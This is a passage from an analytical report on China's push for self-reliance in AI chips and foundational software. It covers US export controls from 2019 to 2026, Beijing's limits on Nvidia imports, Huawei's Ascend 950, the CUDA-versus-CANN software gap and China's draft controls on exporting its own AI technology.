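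Allen's argument also allows for considerable American influence. He wrote that the ZTE crisis and related American actions turned self-sufficiency in chips from one of many "nice to have" economic goals into an urgent matter of national security. He had reached much the same conclusion in 2019, that the aim was old but American restrictions had made it more urgent. His argument and the MERICS one partly address different questions, because they concern different American actions.

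Most of the evidence favours the view that American pressure sped up an existing drive. IGCC and MERICS's *China’s AI Development Model in an Era of Technological Deglobalization* (2024) says that the party had long promoted Chinese innovation for security reasons, but that American policies now made greater self-reliance in AI a necessity. The Asia Society similarly says that Xi's concern "grew more pressing" after American tariffs, sanctions and export controls. The best evidence is Xi's own remark in the autumn of 2018 that unilateralism and trade protectionism were "forcing us to travel the road of self-reliance". Allen, who quotes the remark, adds that state media removed the phrase "self-reliance" from their international editions.

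Spending on the chip fund followed a similar pattern. According to MERICS, the first phase was worth 139 billion yuan. The second, which followed the ZTE ban, was worth 204 billion, and the third, announced after the 2022 controls, was worth 340 billion. The increases fit the view that pressure added to an existing effort, although a growing industry would probably have needed more money anyway.

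It is harder to say how much of the later acceleration was due to the October 2022 controls. OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, which showed Chinese leaders that their companies had fallen behind at a time when the economy was already weak. Singer and Sheehan write in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025) that the controls looked like a major and perhaps existential risk at the time. The controls ended up having a modest effect because Chinese firms had stockpiled chips and the American chip designer Nvidia made new models that complied with the rules. Fear of their potential effect could still have driven policy, but so could ChatGPT's release.

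The 2018 sentence shows that the aim predates the October 2022 controls. But it came after the ZTE ban, so Xi's statements from before the ban are better evidence of what he wanted without that pressure.

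## What China has done about chips and foundational software

When Xi spoke in October 2018, most Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best AI chips. They no longer can, and China now designs and makes its own AI chips. But its chip factories still depend on foreign machines, and most of its AI developers still use American software.

### American controls since 2019

After the ZTE ban, the United States went from punishing one company to restricting a whole country's access to advanced chips.

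| Date | American action | What it cut off or allowed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Put Huawei, China's largest telecommunications company, on the Entity List | Cut off American parts, chip-design software and Google's phone services, except under licence |
| May to December 2020 | Extended the Huawei ban to foreign factories using American tools; listed SMIC, China's largest contract chip maker | TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips; SMIC lost American tools for its most advanced production |
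| August 2022 | Controlled design software for the next type of transistor | Cut off tools for designing future generations of chips |
| October 2022 | Controlled advanced chips and chipmaking tools for all of China | Cut off Nvidia's A100 and H100, equipment for advanced factories and help from American engineers |
| October 2023 | Tightened the limits | Cut off Nvidia's A800 and H800 and more chipmaking tools |
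| December 2024 | Added high-bandwidth memory | Cut off the fast memory that AI chips need, and more chipmaking tools |
| April to July 2025 | Stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 and of chip-design software, then relented on both | Allowed both again by the end of July |
| January 2026 | Agreed to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 | Allowed a much stronger chip than the H20, case by case |
| November 2026 | Restricted foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Cut off much of the rented access to chips China cannot buy |

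Several of these steps closed gaps in earlier ones. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to comply with the 2022 limits, so the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed the limits to cover those chips in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia then designed the H20. Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries, a gap the November 2026 rule addresses.

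The law firm Morrison Foerster summarises the rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Since 19 November, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. They also need one for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. The rule also makes it harder for foreign factories to treat chips from unapproved designers as free of controls.

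Washington has also dropped or paused some controls. In May 2025 it said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Framework, although a year later BIS (2026) reminded exporters that licence requirements apply to Chinese-owned companies wherever they are. In September 2025 Washington extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by companies already under restrictions, then suspended that rule until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

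### Beijing's limits on Nvidia

The H200 is a 2024 chip from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which newer chips have overtaken. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), sellers must show that American customers are not waiting for the same chips. Shipments to China may not exceed half of those to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before they ship.

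Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, but *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) still described deliveries as negligible in July. The first chips reached TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and the internet company Tencent in August, after Beijing granted import licences case by case. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), each company's allowance was understood to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. They were to be kept in Hong Kong, which Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* pointed out could not power them.

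AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) cites Reuters reports that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong by November, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The stored chips were reportedly awaiting Beijing's approval, so it is unclear whether they were meant to stay in Hong Kong. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products to China in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without explanation that it had stopped shipping them and had no current plans for more.

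These limits are strong evidence that Beijing will give up some computing power now for the sake of self-reliance. Chinese companies wanted more chips than they could get, yet the government kept out most of those Washington had approved. It let some in, which fits Xi's 2016 advice to sort technologies into those China could import and those it had to create itself.

### The layers of a Chinese AI chip

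To make AI chips without foreign help, a country needs to design and fabricate them, build the fabrication machines, and produce the memory that goes beside the chips. Huawei's current chip, the Ascend 950, is a good example of China's efforts because Huawei has been under American restrictions longer than any other Chinese AI chip maker.

Huawei's own engineers designed the Ascend 950 and the connections that link it to other chips. This is the most Chinese layer, though it is hard to know how much foreign design software they still use. Huawei lost access to new versions of the American tools in 2019 and said in 2023 that it had developed replacements with Chinese partners for chips at 14 nanometres and above. The Ascend 950 is almost certainly more advanced than that. (Smaller numbers of nanometres mean newer manufacturing methods.)

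Huawei does not name the chip's manufacturer, but it is almost certainly SMIC. TSMC and Samsung cannot make Huawei's chips without an American licence, and no other Chinese company has shown that it can make chips this advanced in quantity. However, when researchers took apart an older Ascend chip in 2024, they found a component from TSMC. TSMC then cut off a Chinese customer suspected of passing TSMC products to Huawei.

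China depends on foreign suppliers most for manufacturing equipment. Lithography machines print circuit patterns on silicon with light, and the most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these, and the Dutch government has never allowed one to go to China. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC uses ASML's older machines and prints some layers several times, which raises costs and spoils more chips. According to a 2024 assessment included in the Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot*, a Chinese machine of the older type was still far behind ASML's. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine that had not yet produced a working chip.

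High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips that feeds data to the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it. Huawei says the Ascend 950 uses memory that Huawei designed itself, and it plans to present a design at an engineering conference in February 2027, according to すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026). Huawei has not said who makes the memory chips in the stack. The most likely Chinese supplier is CXMT, which was valued at $85 billion in a record Shanghai share offering, according to a headline in the South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping says ‘one country’ cannot monopolise AI* (2026).

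One Chinese company designs the Ascend 950 and another almost certainly makes it, but the factory could not have been built without foreign machines. ASML and its American and Japanese counterparts can withhold spare parts, servicing and newer models, though they cannot easily take back machines they have already sold.

### Speed, output and market share

The Ascend 950 is behind a chip that Nvidia released two years earlier, according to the companies' published figures. The table uses the version of the Ascend 950 meant for training.

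| Chip | 8-bit calculations per second | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 1 quadrillion | 144 gigabytes | 4 terabytes per second |
| Nvidia H200, which Washington licenses for China | 2 quadrillion | 141 gigabytes | 4.8 terabytes per second |
| Nvidia B300, which it does not | About 4.5 quadrillion | 288 gigabytes | 8 terabytes per second |

American regulators rate a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. Huawei's Ascend 950 scores about 8,000 and Nvidia's H200 about 15,800. The January 2026 rule lets companies apply to sell China chips scoring up to 21,000, more than twice the Ascend's score. The scores are based on maximum speeds, and real programs run slower on both companies' chips.

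Huawei makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. It connects them in "supernodes", groups that work as a single computer. ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that one supernode can hold up to 8,192 Ascend 950 chips. This gives a customer a powerful machine but uses more electricity. Supernodes don't ease the national chip shortage, and may worsen it, because each one uses so many chips.

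Huawei does not publish its chip output. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its previous chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. A year later Huawei said that customers had deployed more than 1,000 supernodes of 910Cs, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). At the standard 384 chips per supernode, that would be at least 384,000, which makes the Bloomberg figure plausible but does not confirm it.

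Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated in December 2025 that the chips Huawei made in 2026 would have about 4% of the combined computing power of Nvidia's. McGuire, who supports the controls, based his estimate on Huawei's published schedule, which put the next chip's release at the end of 2027. Huawei now plans to release a version of that chip in early 2027, with 2.4 times the memory bandwidth of the Ascend 950, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). The gap may therefore be closing a little faster than he expected, though it would still be very large.

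Figures for the Chinese market vary widely. The research firm IDC estimated that Chinese suppliers accounted for about 41% of AI chips shipped in China in 2025 and Nvidia for about 55%. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that his company's share of the market for advanced chips had fallen from 95% to zero. IDC counted the whole year's shipments, including H20s from before Nvidia lost its sales, while Huang was describing the market that autumn and had reason to make the controls look costly. According to the headline on James's August 2026 article, homemade chips "corner the China market". Beijing's limits on the H200 make this believable for new purchases in the mainland, but market shares like these leave out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

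### Software that developers already know

An AI developer usually writes a model in a framework, a set of ready-made tools for building and training models. The framework passes the calculations to lower-level software that controls the chip. On Nvidia chips this is CUDA, which Nvidia released in 2007, and on Ascend chips it is Huawei's CANN.

China has its own AI frameworks, including Baidu's PaddlePaddle and Huawei's MindSpore, but most developers prefer PyTorch, which the American company Meta created. Huawei itself maintains an adapter that runs PyTorch programs on its Ascend chips, and in 2023 it joined the foundation that manages PyTorch. The US government would find it hard to withhold PyTorch, because anyone can copy and change the code, and American export controls do not cover published open-source software.

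CUDA is harder to replace. Nvidia and its users have spent almost two decades writing and tuning small programs, called kernels, for particular calculations such as multiplying tables of numbers. A developer who moves to CANN may find that a kernel is missing or slow, or gives slightly different results. If training then fails, the cause could be the model, the kernel or the chip, and fewer people have posted solutions than for CUDA.

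A company with a deadline will therefore stay with CUDA if it can get Nvidia chips, even if Chinese industry as a whole would gain from a switch. Huawei promised in August 2025 to make CANN open source so that outsiders could help improve it. Beijing's limits on Nvidia purchases probably help CANN more, because companies that cannot buy the H200 have to learn to use something else.

Operating systems matter less for AI than Xi's repeated references to them suggest. Most AI servers run Linux, which is open source, and Huawei and other Chinese companies have their own versions. Replacing Windows in offices and Android on phones has been harder because people need their existing applications. HarmonyOS, Huawei's phone operating system, stopped running Android apps in 2024, so developers had to write new apps for it.

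Chip-design software is a more serious weakness. The American companies Synopsys and Cadence dominate the market, along with a US-headquartered division of Germany's Siemens. The US government stopped their sales to China for about five weeks in 2025. According to a March 2024 article in Jamestown's digest, Chinese companies did not yet have a complete set of domestic tools and would probably become self-sufficient first in those for older kinds of chip.

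### DeepSeek and Huawei's chips

DeepSeek's experience shows that training a model on Chinese chips is much harder than running one. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged the company to use Huawei's Ascend chips after its success the previous winter. DeepSeek could not complete a training run on them, even with Huawei engineers in its offices, so it went back to Nvidia chips for training and still used Ascend to run the model. The newspaper's sources blamed unstable chips, slow connections between them and software weaker than Nvidia's.

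DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026, and Huawei announced its supernodes could run it. DeepSeek said a shortage of high-end computing power was limiting service for the larger version, and that it expected to cut the price substantially once Ascend 950 supernodes were available in quantity. Huawei's cloud service for the chip opened in China on 30 September, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026).

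Companies have trained other models entirely on Ascend chips. Huawei used about 6,000 of them to train a very large language model in 2025. In January 2026 the Beijing company Zhipu released an image generator that it had trained on Ascend servers with MindSpore. Training on Chinese hardware is therefore possible, but the largest of these models came from Huawei, which makes the chips and can fix its own software.

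### Money, orders and the five-year plan

Besides the national chip fund, the state set up a 60 billion yuan fund for AI in January 2025. Some local governments have also cut electricity bills for data centres that use Chinese chips, which offsets part of the cost of running less efficient hardware.

The state's power as a customer may matter more, because Chinese chip makers need buyers who will tolerate faults in their early products. In November 2025 Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding had to use domestic AI chips, and that those in the early stages of construction had to remove foreign ones. A month later it reported that chip makers adding capacity had to buy at least half their equipment from Chinese suppliers. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and Beijing had published neither rule. Beijing has announced a 20% price advantage in government purchasing for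 goods made in China, which took effect in January 2026, but foreign companies with Chinese factories can qualify.

The party's October 2025 proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in key core technologies, including integrated circuits and foundational software. This wording is much closer to what later writers have read into Xi's 2018 sentence than anything in the readout of that session.

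### Self-reliance in February, openness in July

In February 2026, on his first domestic inspection tour of the year, Xi visited what People's Daily's *Xi's commitment to the people* (2026) calls a national information technology innovation park in Beijing. The park's Chinese name makes the point of the visit clearer because it contains 信创, the usual abbreviation for the state's programme to replace foreign computers and software. Xi said there that self-reliance in science and technology was the "key" to building a great modern socialist country. The article also repeats his line that China cannot ask for, buy or beg for core technologies, and adds that innovation will keep the country's future "firmly in its own hands". That last phrase is the newspaper's wording, not a record of what Xi said in the park, so it is evidence only of how familiar the phrase has become.

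In July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi said that AI should not be "a solo performance by any single country". Newsday's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026) reports that he also objected to "overstretching" national security and offered developing countries 5,000 training places. Beijing Review's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) adds that he encouraged open-source development and called for AI to be "secure and controllable", which he said meant keeping it under human control. He had made the same demand about risk in 2018.

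As in 2018, Xi called for both self-reliance and openness. He also wants other countries to use Chinese technology. Huawei opened its Ascend 950 cloud service to foreign customers on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry also proposed export controls on 23 of the country's own AI technologies, including some for models, AI agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

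The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. But a government has little reason to control technology that foreigners can easily get elsewhere, so the draft suggests that Beijing now believes it has some AI technology worth withholding. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, so foreign users could keep the open Chinese models they have already downloaded.
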